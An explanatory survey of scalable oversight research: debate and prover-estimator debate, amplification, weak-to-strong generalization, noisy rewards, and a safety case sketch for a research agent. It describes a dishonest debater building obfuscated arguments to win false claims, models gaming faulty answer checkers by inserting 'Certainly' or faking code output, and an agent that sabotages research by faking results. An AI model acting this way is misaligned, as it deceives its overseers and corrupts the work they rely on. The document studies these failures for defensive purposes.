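*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether a trait planted in one model grows as successive models train on one another's output. The trait mostly stayed level or faded. When each cycle trained a fresh model to imitate its predecessor's text, some of the trait was lost. In the few cases where the trait grew, output quality usually collapsed too, and changing the random seed generally removed the growth. The main exception was a method that trains a model to prefer some outputs over others. When each cycle continued from the previous model, this training kept pushing the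 model towards its predecessor and away from the original. Restarting from the original model each cycle eliminated the effect.

The study looked at traits rather than wrong answers to questions, and no step in the experiment combined several answers into one, so it tested only the copying half of amplification. It suggests that copying alone seldom multiplies a fault. But if a model is wrong 1 percent of the time, a team of perfect copies that needs ten right answers will still be wrong nearly 10 percent of the time.

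### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a remedy called reliability amplification, in which the team gets several answers and votes on them before using one. In the simplest version, three copies of the model discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then approves any number of the three proposals, and the program picks at random among those with the most approvals. If one copy has gone wrong, the other two can outvote it.

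Suppose three copies vote on each of 100 subquestions, each copy errs independently 1 percent of the time, and the vote is wrong only when at least two copies err. Voting lowers the error rate to 0.03 percent and raises the chance that all 100 subanswers are right from 37 percent to 97 percent. If the errors are fixed, that chance stays at 37 percent because all three copies give the same wrong answer.

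Even when errors are independent, voting has to remove them faster than combining answers adds them. Suppose each round of amplification combines ten answers, all of which must be right, and then takes a majority vote among three such results. A model that starts with a 0.1 percent error rate improves to 0.03 percent after one round and 0.003 percent after two. A model that starts at 1 percent deteriorates to 2.6 percent, then 13 percent, then 86 percent. Repeated amplification makes the model more reliable only if its starting error rate is below about a third of one percent. So even a modest error rate in the first human answers could make the whole process fail.

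The vote itself can also fail. Schulman discusses a formula from John von Neumann's work on building reliable computers out of unreliable parts. If each of three inputs is wrong with probability a, and the majority step itself errs with probability e, the output is wrong with probability

(1 − e)(a³ + 3a²(1 − a)) + e((1 − a)³ + 3a(1 − a)²).

Voting on three answers helps only if e, the chance that the person combining them makes a mistake, is lower than a, the chance that each answer is wrong. When the answers are good, even a small e removes the benefit. With a and e both at 1 percent, the output is wrong 1.03 percent of the time, slightly more often than a single answer. Once e reaches one in six, voting is less reliable than a single answer whenever that answer is better than a coin flip.

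Christiano's scheme has other requirements that a computer circuit does not. The copies must be able to agree. Suppose a question has 99 acceptable answers and one harmful one. If the copies that choose acceptable answers can't settle on the same one, a vote can't separate good from bad. Copies also can't vote step by step on a long task if each is following a different plan. They need similar ability too, since one faulty copy that is much cleverer than the others might persuade them to agree with it.

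*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) analyzes a similar scheme in which a model proposes several next steps and then selects one. This can fail because no proposal is useful, or because the selector passes over a useful one. If each proposal is independently useful with probability α, the chance that all k are useless is at most (1 − α)ᵏ. With α at 30 percent and ten proposals, that is under 3 percent. More proposals don't make the selector more reliable. Reducing its errors requires repeated, independent checks when selecting.

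The theorem limits the chance of failure at each reasoning step actually reached, and the chance that any step fails is at most the sum of those limits. This bound holds even if mistakes on different questions are related. However, repeated answers to the same question need to be independent, and systematic human error removes that independence.

### Obfuscated arguments

The errors described so far are honest mistakes by the people or models answering the subquestions. In debate, a dishonest proposer can also choose how to divide the claim. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew little physics. They found that a dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal flaw that neither side can locate.

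Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A debater who wants to argue that it has no factors picks some size X and makes two claims: no prime factor is smaller than X, and none is larger. A quick test shows both debaters that the number does have factors, so they know at least one of the claims is false. But the opponent can't always tell which one to attack. If it could, it could keep narrowing the range until it found a factor, which neither debater is able to do.

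The trick also works without large numbers. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, as far as anyone in the debate knows. The debater then argues "A" and "if A, then F". The conditional is false if A is true and true if A is false, so exactly one of the two claims is false. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, and every round doubles the number of claims while leaving exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding the flaw.

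An honest argument can look almost the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. A dishonest critic of the true claim with 100 necessary parts can say, "I can't tell you which part is wrong, but each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, so the whole thing probably fails." An honest critic of an obfuscated argument with 100 parts can't make a stronger objection, even though one of those parts is false.

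Errors by the judge can hide that difference. If the judge checks all 100 parts and misjudges 1 percent of them, the honest argument will appear to have one flaw on average, and the dishonest argument two. That error rate would be harmless if the results were averaged, but here it is as large as the difference the judge has to detect. In one honest argument about physics that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the debaters' widest disagreement over a final claim was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent confidence. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

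Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. A reply to their post describes an equivalent problem in amplification. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, and the resulting tree can look just like a sound one unless somebody expands all of it.

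### Prover-estimator debate, move by move

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes the critic's task. The proposer, here called the prover, still divides the claim into parts. The critic, called the estimator, now only has to say how likely each part is to be true, instead of finding the false part. The prover then has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

Before the first round, the prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. The program draws a yes or no at random with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer. Each round then goes as follows:

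1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, which a fixed rule combines into a verdict.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of others.
4. The program draws true-or-false values for the subclaims from those probabilities and applies the rule. On average, the result is the probability of the current claim that the estimator's new numbers imply.
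5. If the new numbers disagree with the old probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the gap. If they disagree in the other direction, it loses.
6. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

A person judges the last claim in the chain, and the prover's reward depends on the difference between the person's answer and the estimator's probability. The evidence for this claim comes from a fresh evaluation of the prover, without access to the debate so far, so the prover can't tailor the evidence to the argument. The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor each round.

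Suppose the prover defends a false claim made up of 100 parts, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can still defeat the argument by giving each part a 99 percent probability of being true and adding that exactly one is false. Together these imply that the whole claim is false, which is consistent with the low probability the estimator gave it at the start. If the prover picks any part and says that 99 percent is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average it gains nothing.

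### The stability condition

A dishonest estimator can say the same about a true claim, that each of its 100 parts is 99 percent likely to be true and exactly one is false. The honest prover knows that all 100 are true, but it can show an error of only one percentage point in the estimate for any one part. The protocol is therefore guaranteed to reward a true answer only if the prover has a stable argument for it.

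Let z stand for the list of subanswers and M for the rule that combines them. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way the errors might depend on one another,

if Pr[zᵢ is wrong] ≤ ε for every part i, then Pr[M(z) is wrong] ≤ ρε.

When the parts are combined, a small doubt about each one can grow by at most a factor of ρ. This factor is large for a conjunction, in which every part must be true, and small when the answer depends on a clear majority of the parts.

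| How the parts support the claim | ρ | Greatest doubt about the claim if each part is 1 percent doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 parts must be true | 100 | 100 percent |
| Most of 99 studies must support it, and all 99 do | 1.98 | about 2 percent |
| Most of 99 studies must support it, and 66 do | 3.88 | about 4 percent |

The estimator may assume that the errors never coincide, which raises the doubt about the conjunction from the 63 percent calculated earlier to 100 percent. Overturning a unanimous set of 99 studies takes 50 errors at once, which can happen at most 2 percent of the time if the average number of errors is just under one.

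The definition has changed since the paper first appeared in 2025. The original definition limited errors in each part's probability given the answers to earlier parts, which led to a mistake in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the mistake, and the revised paper of July 2026 lists them as authors.

Under the corrected definition, the stakes rise by a factor of ρ per round, which is why an honest prover wins. Suppose ρ is 4, there are three levels of subclaims, and the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 20 percent, an error of 80 percentage points. For its estimates to be consistent, it must be wrong by at least 20 points about some subclaim, by 5 points about some part of that subclaim, and by 1.25 points about some part at the bottom level. The errors can shrink by a factor of four at each level, but the stakes grow by the same factor.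 If the errors shrink any faster, the estimates are inconsistent, and the prover collects the reward for that inconsistency in an earlier round.

Stability matters only for this half of the proof. The half that protects against false claims works for any argument, because an estimator with well-chosen probabilities leaves a lying prover nothing to exploit. When the only available argument is fragile, the prover loses whether its claim is true or false, so the protocol stays safe but becomes less useful. Irving's proposal for letting the critic overwrite a small share of human answers has the same drawback. However, a prover needs only one stable argument for its answer, and training rewards it for finding one.

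"Safety" here is an average over the training questions, so the judge may still reach wrong verdicts on some of them. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, because constructing it requires the true answers to the subclaims, which nobody has in practice. The estimator's size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so a claim with 100 parts would have to be split over several levels.

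Splitting a conjunction into levels does not make it easier to defend. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of levels. If a claim has ten necessary parts, and each of those has ten of its own, then ρ is 10 and the number of debates is 10², or 100. This is no better than checking one of the 100 parts at random.

### Where stable arguments could come from

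Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that a prover can make an argument stable if enough independent evidence supports each of its lowest-level claims. This is the same construction as von Neumann's majority vote. They leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a human judge can tell if it is really independent.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum note that its author says no specialist had checked, works out what happens when errors in the evidence are correlated. Suppose all the evidence rests on one faulty source, so every piece fails together 1 percent of the time. Each piece looks 99 percent reliable on inspection, and a majority vote still fails 1 percent of the time, however many pieces there are. Weaker correlation also limits how much extra evidence can help. If the errors have a pairwise correlation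 of only 0.01, no amount of evidence reduces the variance of the average further than 100 independent pieces would. The arithmetic is standard and correct, and it fits the earlier example of pharmacists who all learned from the same outdated list.

In the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. The protocol doesn't solve the examples that she and Christiano gave in 2020. The difficulty in those examples was always recognising long honest arguments, since a protocol can be safe against obfuscation simply by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. Barnes preferred a protocol that detects whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. A mathematician can often see at once whether a proposed lemma is right, even when the full proof is long, and such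 a protocol could accept that kind of argument.

Irving agreed and added that most scalable oversight experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes also acknowledged that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have used poor tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. If so, stable arguments may be more common than those experiments suggest, but nobody has measured how common they are.

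### The human answer at the end of the chain

Like the theorem on doubly-efficient debate, the proof treats the human oracle's answers as true. These answers at the bottom level determine what counts as correct at every higher level, so if people make a mistake at the bottom, the protocol rewards the prover for the conclusion that follows from it.

Even a small random error rate can undo the honest prover's advantage. In the example with ρ equal to 4, the estimator lied by 80 percentage points about the top claim but was off by only 1.25 points on the last one. It gave that last claim a probability of 98.75 percent, so an honest prover that calls the estimate too low gains if people always confirm the claim. If people wrongly reject true claims 2 percent of the time, they confirm it only 98 percent of the time, and the honest prover loses on average. Including the small reward from the opening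 draw, the prover breaks even at an error rate of about 1.3 percent. More levels or a larger ρ would lower that rate.

A dishonest prover can gain much more from a systematic error. Suppose people always accept a certain false claim, and the estimator correctly rates it unlikely, with a probability of 2 percent. A prover that steers the debate to that claim and calls the estimate too low gains 0.98, at the highest stakes in the game. An honest prover facing an honest estimator in the same game earns 1/256, or about 0.004. The estimator can prevent this only by predicting what people will say instead of what is true.

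Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, doubted that even this defence would work, because people's answers can be inconsistent. They may approve of a treatment when told that it saves 90 patients in 100, but disapprove when told that ten in 100 die. An estimator must then either contradict itself by matching people on both claims or disagree with them on one. The prover can collect the reward either way, because it writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue next. In reply, Irving suggested looking for other protocols that tolerate some kinds of systematic error.

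### An attempt to train the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made what they describe as the first complete attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. They started the prover and the estimator as copies of the same small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and trained each separately. No people took part. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the claims at the bottom of each debate by majority vote over several checks.

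Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. The estimator was trained in every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, while the prover was trained by reinforcement learning in every fifth iteration. This schedule follows the theory, which assumes that the estimator has time to adapt to each version of the prover.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent without improving, and the prover's average reward was mostly below zero. A measure of how far the prover had moved from its starting point remained almost flat. Versions with three and eight billion parameters showed the same pattern, and the largest took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities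 near 50 percent at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the framework, and the experiment's design supports this. The theorem assumes a prover that can produce a stable argument and answer each of its parts, an estimator that responds well to the prover, and correct verdicts at the bottom of the chain. The experiment had none of these. The subclaims drifted off topic, the estimator was barely better than guessing, and the judge's verdicts were so noisy that rewards were only weakly related to correctness. The prover also trained only once every five iterations, so it got about 20 updates in 100 iterations, which is very little reinforcement learning.

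The paper goes further than its evidence when it calls the failures structural rather than a product of scale. Its models had one to eight billion parameters, which was small by 2026 standards, and its own list of limitations includes model size, computing power and shallow debates. The abstract describes agents that learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover hardly moved from its starting point, so it cannot have learned to exploit much. The experiments also didn't measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

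The study is therefore evidence against this implementation but not against the theorem. In practice, the prover's reward is informative only when the estimator's probabilities and the final verdicts are already fairly good, a difficulty the theorem does not address. Guan and Hou accordingly recommend first making sure the judge's verdicts are stable, using claims that a program can check. They would then collect the prover's subclaims, keep only the coherent ones, and train the estimator on those until its probabilities are reliable. They would train the two models against each other only after that, and would test for hidden flaws once that training is stable.

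## Training examples that are badly chosen or wrongly labelled

Fifty of the 1,000 answers in the drug-safety set are wrong, and none of its questions concerns children. Debate training gives the developer a chance to correct the wrong answers, because all fifty questions come up in training and each time the critic can argue from evidence that the pharmacists overlooked. The judge may still side with the old answer, especially if it learned from the same file.

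None of the 1,000 training questions is about children, so no proposer answers one, no critic or judge examines the answer, and no reward changes how the model handles such questions. After training, its answers about children come from pretraining (the earlier stage, in which it learned from a huge body of text) and from habits it acquired on questions about adults. Better critics and more careful judges improve the verdicts on the training questions, but they don't add questions about children. Amplification has the same weakness. An expert could ask how old the patient is, but a model that imitates the expert will rarely ask if the expert never did so in the recorded examples.

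### Raising the missing case in another debate

The missing case can still come up indirectly. Suppose one question in the set is whether aspirin is a suitable treatment for fever, and the proposer says yes, except for people who have stomach ulcers or take blood thinners. The critic replies that this answer has no age limit, and that aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness, in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. The critic may know this from pretraining, even though it isn't in any of the 1,000 pairs.

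The objection helps only if the judge recognises that the question covers children and knows or can check that the warning is true. The drug-safety pairs mark answers about aspirin as correct although they give no age limit, so a judge trained on them may dismiss the objection as irrelevant. A judge with access to the leaflet in the packet could confirm the warning quickly.

A judge that can't check the critic's claims may also believe a false warning, for example that paracetamol is unsafe for all children. *When does debate help a weak judge?* measured how much judges depend on the critic being right. In one pair of models, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.56 when the critic was wrong.

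If the judge upholds the objection about aspirin, the proposer learns to add an age limit to such answers. It doesn't learn how much paracetamol a six-year-old needs, because no question in the set depends on that. If 970 of the 1,000 questions are explicitly about adults, a good judge will reject any point about children in those debates, so only the other thirty can expose the gap.

### Copying mistakes or generalising past them

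A model trained on imperfect labels may learn to repeat the mistakes. It may also work out the task behind the labels and answer better than whoever wrote them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for the fallible human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. They then measured how much of the gap the student closed:

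performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Here the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically closed about half the gap between that model's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches with correct labels. On the task closest to human feedback, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, models trained on a weaker model's labels usually closed only about 10 percent of the gap.

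The students did copy some mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some errors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

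Larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, but this may not hold when the supervisors are people. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour well because they learn from so much human writing, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than the mistakes of a small model.

Later methods recover more of the gap on benchmarks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents recovered 97 percent of the gap on a chat dataset, compared with the 23 percent that two human researchers had recovered in a week. Both models in that test were small, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain did not carry over to a production model.

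### Why the pattern of wrong labels matters more than their number

Burns and colleagues also compared labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features in that representation, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student did little better than the supervisor. The researchers then flipped some correct labels at random until the labels' accuracy matched the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became far more accurate than the labels themselves.

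A third test added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student roughly matched the supervisor's accuracy from before the flips but did not exceed it. It had filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

The effect of the fifty wrong drug-safety answers depends on whether they are scattered slips or share a source. Suppose sixty of the 1,000 questions concern interactions that the pharmacists' outdated list gets wrong or omits. If the errors are slips scattered over the whole set, only about three of those sixty answers will be wrong, and nothing about the questions predicts which three. If all the errors come from the list, fifty of the sixty answers (83 percent) are wrong, and a simple rule, "follow the old list", predicts them. A model trained on the set would probably learn that rule.

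Agreement between labellers doesn't show that their labels are correct. For one task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators produced perfectly consistent labels that were right only 60 percent of the time. A method that used no human labels, and relied instead on what the model had learned in pretraining, reached 80 percent. But a model can generalise past bad labels only towards something it has already learned. The same method failed when the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, because nothing in pretraining pointed to that preference.

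In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) formalise this for students that learn by linear methods. Such a student inherits the supervisor's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In their example, the supervisors in two settings both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one setting and 6 in the other. Li and Cai also prove that in some cases no amount of unlabelled data can show whether a student will improve on its supervisor. Those cases require some correct labels, though often only a few. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that a pretrained student can outperform its supervisor, assuming the supervisor's systematic bias stays below a set limit.

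These results concern imitation of fixed labels, whereas debate uses reinforcement learning, in which the model's own answers determine which of the judge's errors affect training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews work on unreliable rewards and explains why random errors do limited harm in this setting. If a judge accepts a share p of wrong answers and rejects a share q of right ones, and its errors depend only on whether the answer is right, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − p − q. With p at 10 percent and q at 20 percent, training keeps 70 percent of its signal and still pushes the model in the right direction.

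Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when the errors follow a pattern. They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately put faults into the program that marked the answers:

| Fault in the marking | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower, with a similar final score |
| Rejects correct answers in a certain format | Slower, with a similar final score |
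| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Stalls at a lower score |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower score |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to a score near zero |

Although the last two faults differ only in the word involved, models trained with the "Certainly" fault added the word and went on calculating properly, while those trained with the "python" fault wrote imitation computer code followed by an invented result. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome, and in one comparison the marking scheme with fewer errors did more damage.

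Wrongly rejecting good answers looks harmless in this experiment because the models could give the same answer in another format. They couldn't do that with a yes-or-no question, such as one about a drug combination. If the judge rejects the right answer there, it accepts the wrong one, and training rewards that answer.

### Repairing or discarding bad labels

One remedy is to use debate to improve the labels before the stronger model learns from them. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, combined the two methods as follows:

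1. Two copies of a strong model, Qwen-14B, argue for opposite answers to a question over three turns.
2. A weaker model, Qwen-7B, trains on questions with correct labels, with the debate transcript attached to each question.
3. Four such weak models, each trained on different transcripts, label a second set of questions, and the program averages their predictions.
4. The strong model trains on these labels.

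The experimenters used four datasets and turned every question into a choice between two labels. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset | Weak model alone | Strong model, ordinary weak labels | Strong model, labels made with debate | Strong model, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
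| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH (people's preferences between replies) | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

Debate raised the share of the gap recovered from 44 to 76 percent on SciQ and from 35 to 70 percent on AnthropicHH. These percentages are large because the gaps are small, between 2 and 4 points, and debate added about one point or less. On AnthropicHH, even the model trained on correct labels did no better than chance, so the 70 percent recovery means very little.

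Much of the gain also came from using four weak models. With one weak model and its debate transcripts, the strong model scored 91.7 percent on SciQ, against 91.5 percent without debate. With four weak models, it scored 91.8 percent when they shared transcripts and 92.6 percent when each had different ones. Varied arguments seem to have helped more than debate itself. Extending the debates beyond three turns lowered accuracy, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the debaters' difficulty with long transcripts.

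The experiment is modest evidence that debate can remove some of a weak labeller's errors. It did not test mistakes in the original human data, because the weak models learned from correct labels. It also did not test missing cases, because the training and test questions came from the same datasets.

A developer can also discard labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a weak model's answer was right, based on that model's internal activity. They kept only the answers rated most likely to be right as training labels. In one test of general knowledge, a strong model scored 74.7 percent after training on unfiltered labels, 80.9 percent after training on filtered labels and 81.2 percent after training on correct labels. The filter needs some correctly labelled examples from a similar task, and it worked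 less well when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

Filtering out wrongly labelled examples can leave a training set badly chosen. If a filter correctly flagged the sixty interaction questions in the drug-safety set as unreliable and removed them all, the model would no longer learn the outdated rule, but it would have no examples of those interactions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute part of their method's success to the easy examples it tends to keep, so hard examples may be the most likely to be removed.

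A different approach is to tell the model about the fault. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), the model sees a description of its evaluator during training and a description of an ideal evaluator once it is in use. The developer might describe the training evaluator as pharmacists working from an old list, but can do so only if they know about the list.

### How far training reaches beyond its examples

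Correct labels don't make up for kinds of examples missing from the training data. Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct first moves of easy chess puzzles, with a maximum difficulty rating that ranged from 800 to 1,300, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2,000. On these hard puzzles, the models did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. They did improve on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of about 1,500. Similarly, a model trained on adult patients might give sound advice about a sixteen-year-old but poor advice about a newborn.

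Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how well models learn to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones when the training set is unbalanced. In their training sets, 50, 99 or 100 percent of the commands were safe. The methods they tested use no labels for this task, though some use labels from an easier one. No method worked reliably on the unbalanced sets, and combining several only partly helped. Some of these methods work by finding the main contrast in the data, and a set with no malicious commands doesn't contain the contrast between safe and malicious ones.

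### What the 2025 safety case sketch requires

No training set covers every future question, so developers need a plan for the questions it leaves out. Buhl and colleagues propose one in their sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. It is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

The setting is an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman agent for its own research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The argument makes four claims:

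1. Debate training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to optimally.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the agent is in use.
4. So few errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim depends on human data. Verdicts from people, or from a model that simulates them, must reliably reward correct answers on the questions the judge faces in debates, which may differ from the questions people usually hear. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing people's verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but point out that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers. They don't know how low the rate of systematic error has to be, and expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

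The third claim deals with questions missing from the training set. During use, every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developer regularly retrains the agent on the verdicts. If researchers start asking about a topic that training left out, their questions become training examples.

The finished paper gets a stricter check. A version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate catches flaws that a single debate misses by chance, but not flaws that the judge always overlooks.

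Buhl and colleagues also require evidence that the models fully explore their options in training, because training cannot reinforce a strategy that a model never tries. They say nobody yet knows how to obtain such evidence.

### Why single mistakes must be cheap

Retraining comes after the mistake, so the plan works only where a few mistakes do little harm. Buhl and colleagues take their definition of such a low-stakes setting from Paul Christiano. If one bad decision costs at most c, and the developer retrains after every k decisions, then c × k must be small compared with everything at stake. Over T decisions, the total loss grows at most in proportion to

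ck√T + cεT,

where ε is the share of errors that remains even after successful debate training. The first term covers the cost of adapting to new kinds of question. When use grows a hundredfold, this term grows only tenfold, so the loss per decision falls. The second term covers errors that debate fails to correct, and it grows in step with use. Continued training can therefore make up for a gap in the questions, but not for a judge that keeps approving the same wrong answer.

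Suppose a company releases a model trained on the drug-safety set. The model answers 1,000 questions a day, 40 of them about children, and gets 12 of those 40 (30 percent) wrong. The company holds a debate on every answer and retrains the model once a week. Each retraining cuts the error rate on questions about children to a fifth of what it was.

| Week | Error rate on questions about children | Wrong answers about children |
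|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 percent | 84 |
| 2 | 6 percent | about 17 |
| 3 | 1.2 percent | about 3 |

The gap causes about 105 wrong answers before it closes. Without retraining, it would cause 84 a week, or more than 4,000 a year. If the company retrained daily and the model learned as much from each case, the total would fall to about 58, but the model would still give 12 wrong answers on the first day.

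Whether 105 errors are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. If the model only suggests which leaflet a pharmacist should read, the errors waste some of the pharmacist's time. If one error in a hundred seriously injures a child, about one child is injured before the gap closes. Medical advice given directly to the public would therefore probably fail the low-stakes test.

The example also assumes that the judge rules correctly on the new cases. A judge trained on the adult pairs may not, so the company would probably have to pay children's pharmacists to label some of the new cases. If the judge also approves a dangerous drug combination that comes up ten times a week, the model will recommend it about 520 times in the first year, and retraining will reinforce the error.

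Gaps in the data also complicate the fourth claim, because the errors they cause tend to cluster. Suppose sabotage takes at least 20 bad actions, and the agent makes five errors per project on average. If the errors are independent and spread over 1,000 actions, the chance of 20 or more in a project is below one in a million. But if one project in five falls in an area that training left out and produces 25 errors, while the others produce none, the average is still five and a fifth of projects have enough errors for sabotage. Most such errors would be innocent, but Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if it did the most harm possible, because they cannot tell which ones a hostile agent would choose. A developer using their argument would need to know how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

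In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can be disastrous, and the third and fourth claims both fail. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates on possible actions before the agent takes one, but are far from confident this would be enough.

### Which parts have evidence behind them

Buhl and colleagues base their arguments for the third and fourth claims on the loss bound and on the design of the data centre, which limits what the agent can affect. For the second claim, they relied on a proof that was still to come. The theorem on prover-estimator debate now provides one, but it applies only to arguments that small errors cannot overturn, and it assumes the human answers are true.

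The sketch assumes that human verdicts are accurate enough, that useful research questions can be answered with robust arguments, that training explores fully, and that separate runs of the agent cannot coordinate. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

Experiments have tested only the training step. Kenton and colleagues trained models by debate on mathematics problems and, in one test, weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered. With this judge, adding a critic kept the verdicts more reliable, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped further. Both changes also made the trained model more accurate. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference in early tests. Guan and Hou tried training with prover-estimator debate, the protocol the sketch was written around, but it produced little learning. Neither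 experiment continued training while people used the model, so only theory supports the idea that retraining would close a gap in the data.

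## When a critic finds an error in the data

A critic can do little about the missing questions on children in the drug-safety set, but it can challenge all fifty wrong answers. For a challenge to lead to a correction, the critic must meet three conditions. It must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, or the judge learns nothing from it. It must not have learned the same mistake. And it must show the fault in terms the judge can check, or the judge can only guess whether to believe it.

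Even a good critic sometimes objects to correct labels, and a judge who upholds such an objection adds an error to the data. Since most labels in a typical data set are correct, these mistaken objections can easily outnumber the valid ones.

### What one review does to 1,000 answers

Suppose a critic reviews the whole drug-safety set. It flags 80 percent of the 50 wrong answers and 10 percent of the 950 right ones, which makes 40 true flags and 95 false ones. The judge rules on each flag, and the developer reverses the label whenever the judge upholds it. With yes-or-no questions, reversing a wrong label corrects it and reversing a right one spoils it. The judge upholds 90 percent of the true flags, so the outcome depends on how many false ones it upholds:

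| | Judge upholds 20 percent of false flags | Judge upholds 40 percent of false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 36 | 36 |
| Right answers spoiled | 19 | 38 |
| Wrong answers after the review | 33 | 52 |

The review adds as many errors as it removes when the judge upholds about 38 percent of the false flags. That limit is fairly lenient, but it gets stricter as the data get cleaner. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong at the start, the same critic and the better of the two judges would leave about 23 wrong. With this critic and judge, a review adds more errors than it removes whenever fewer than about 27 in 1,000 answers are wrong initially.

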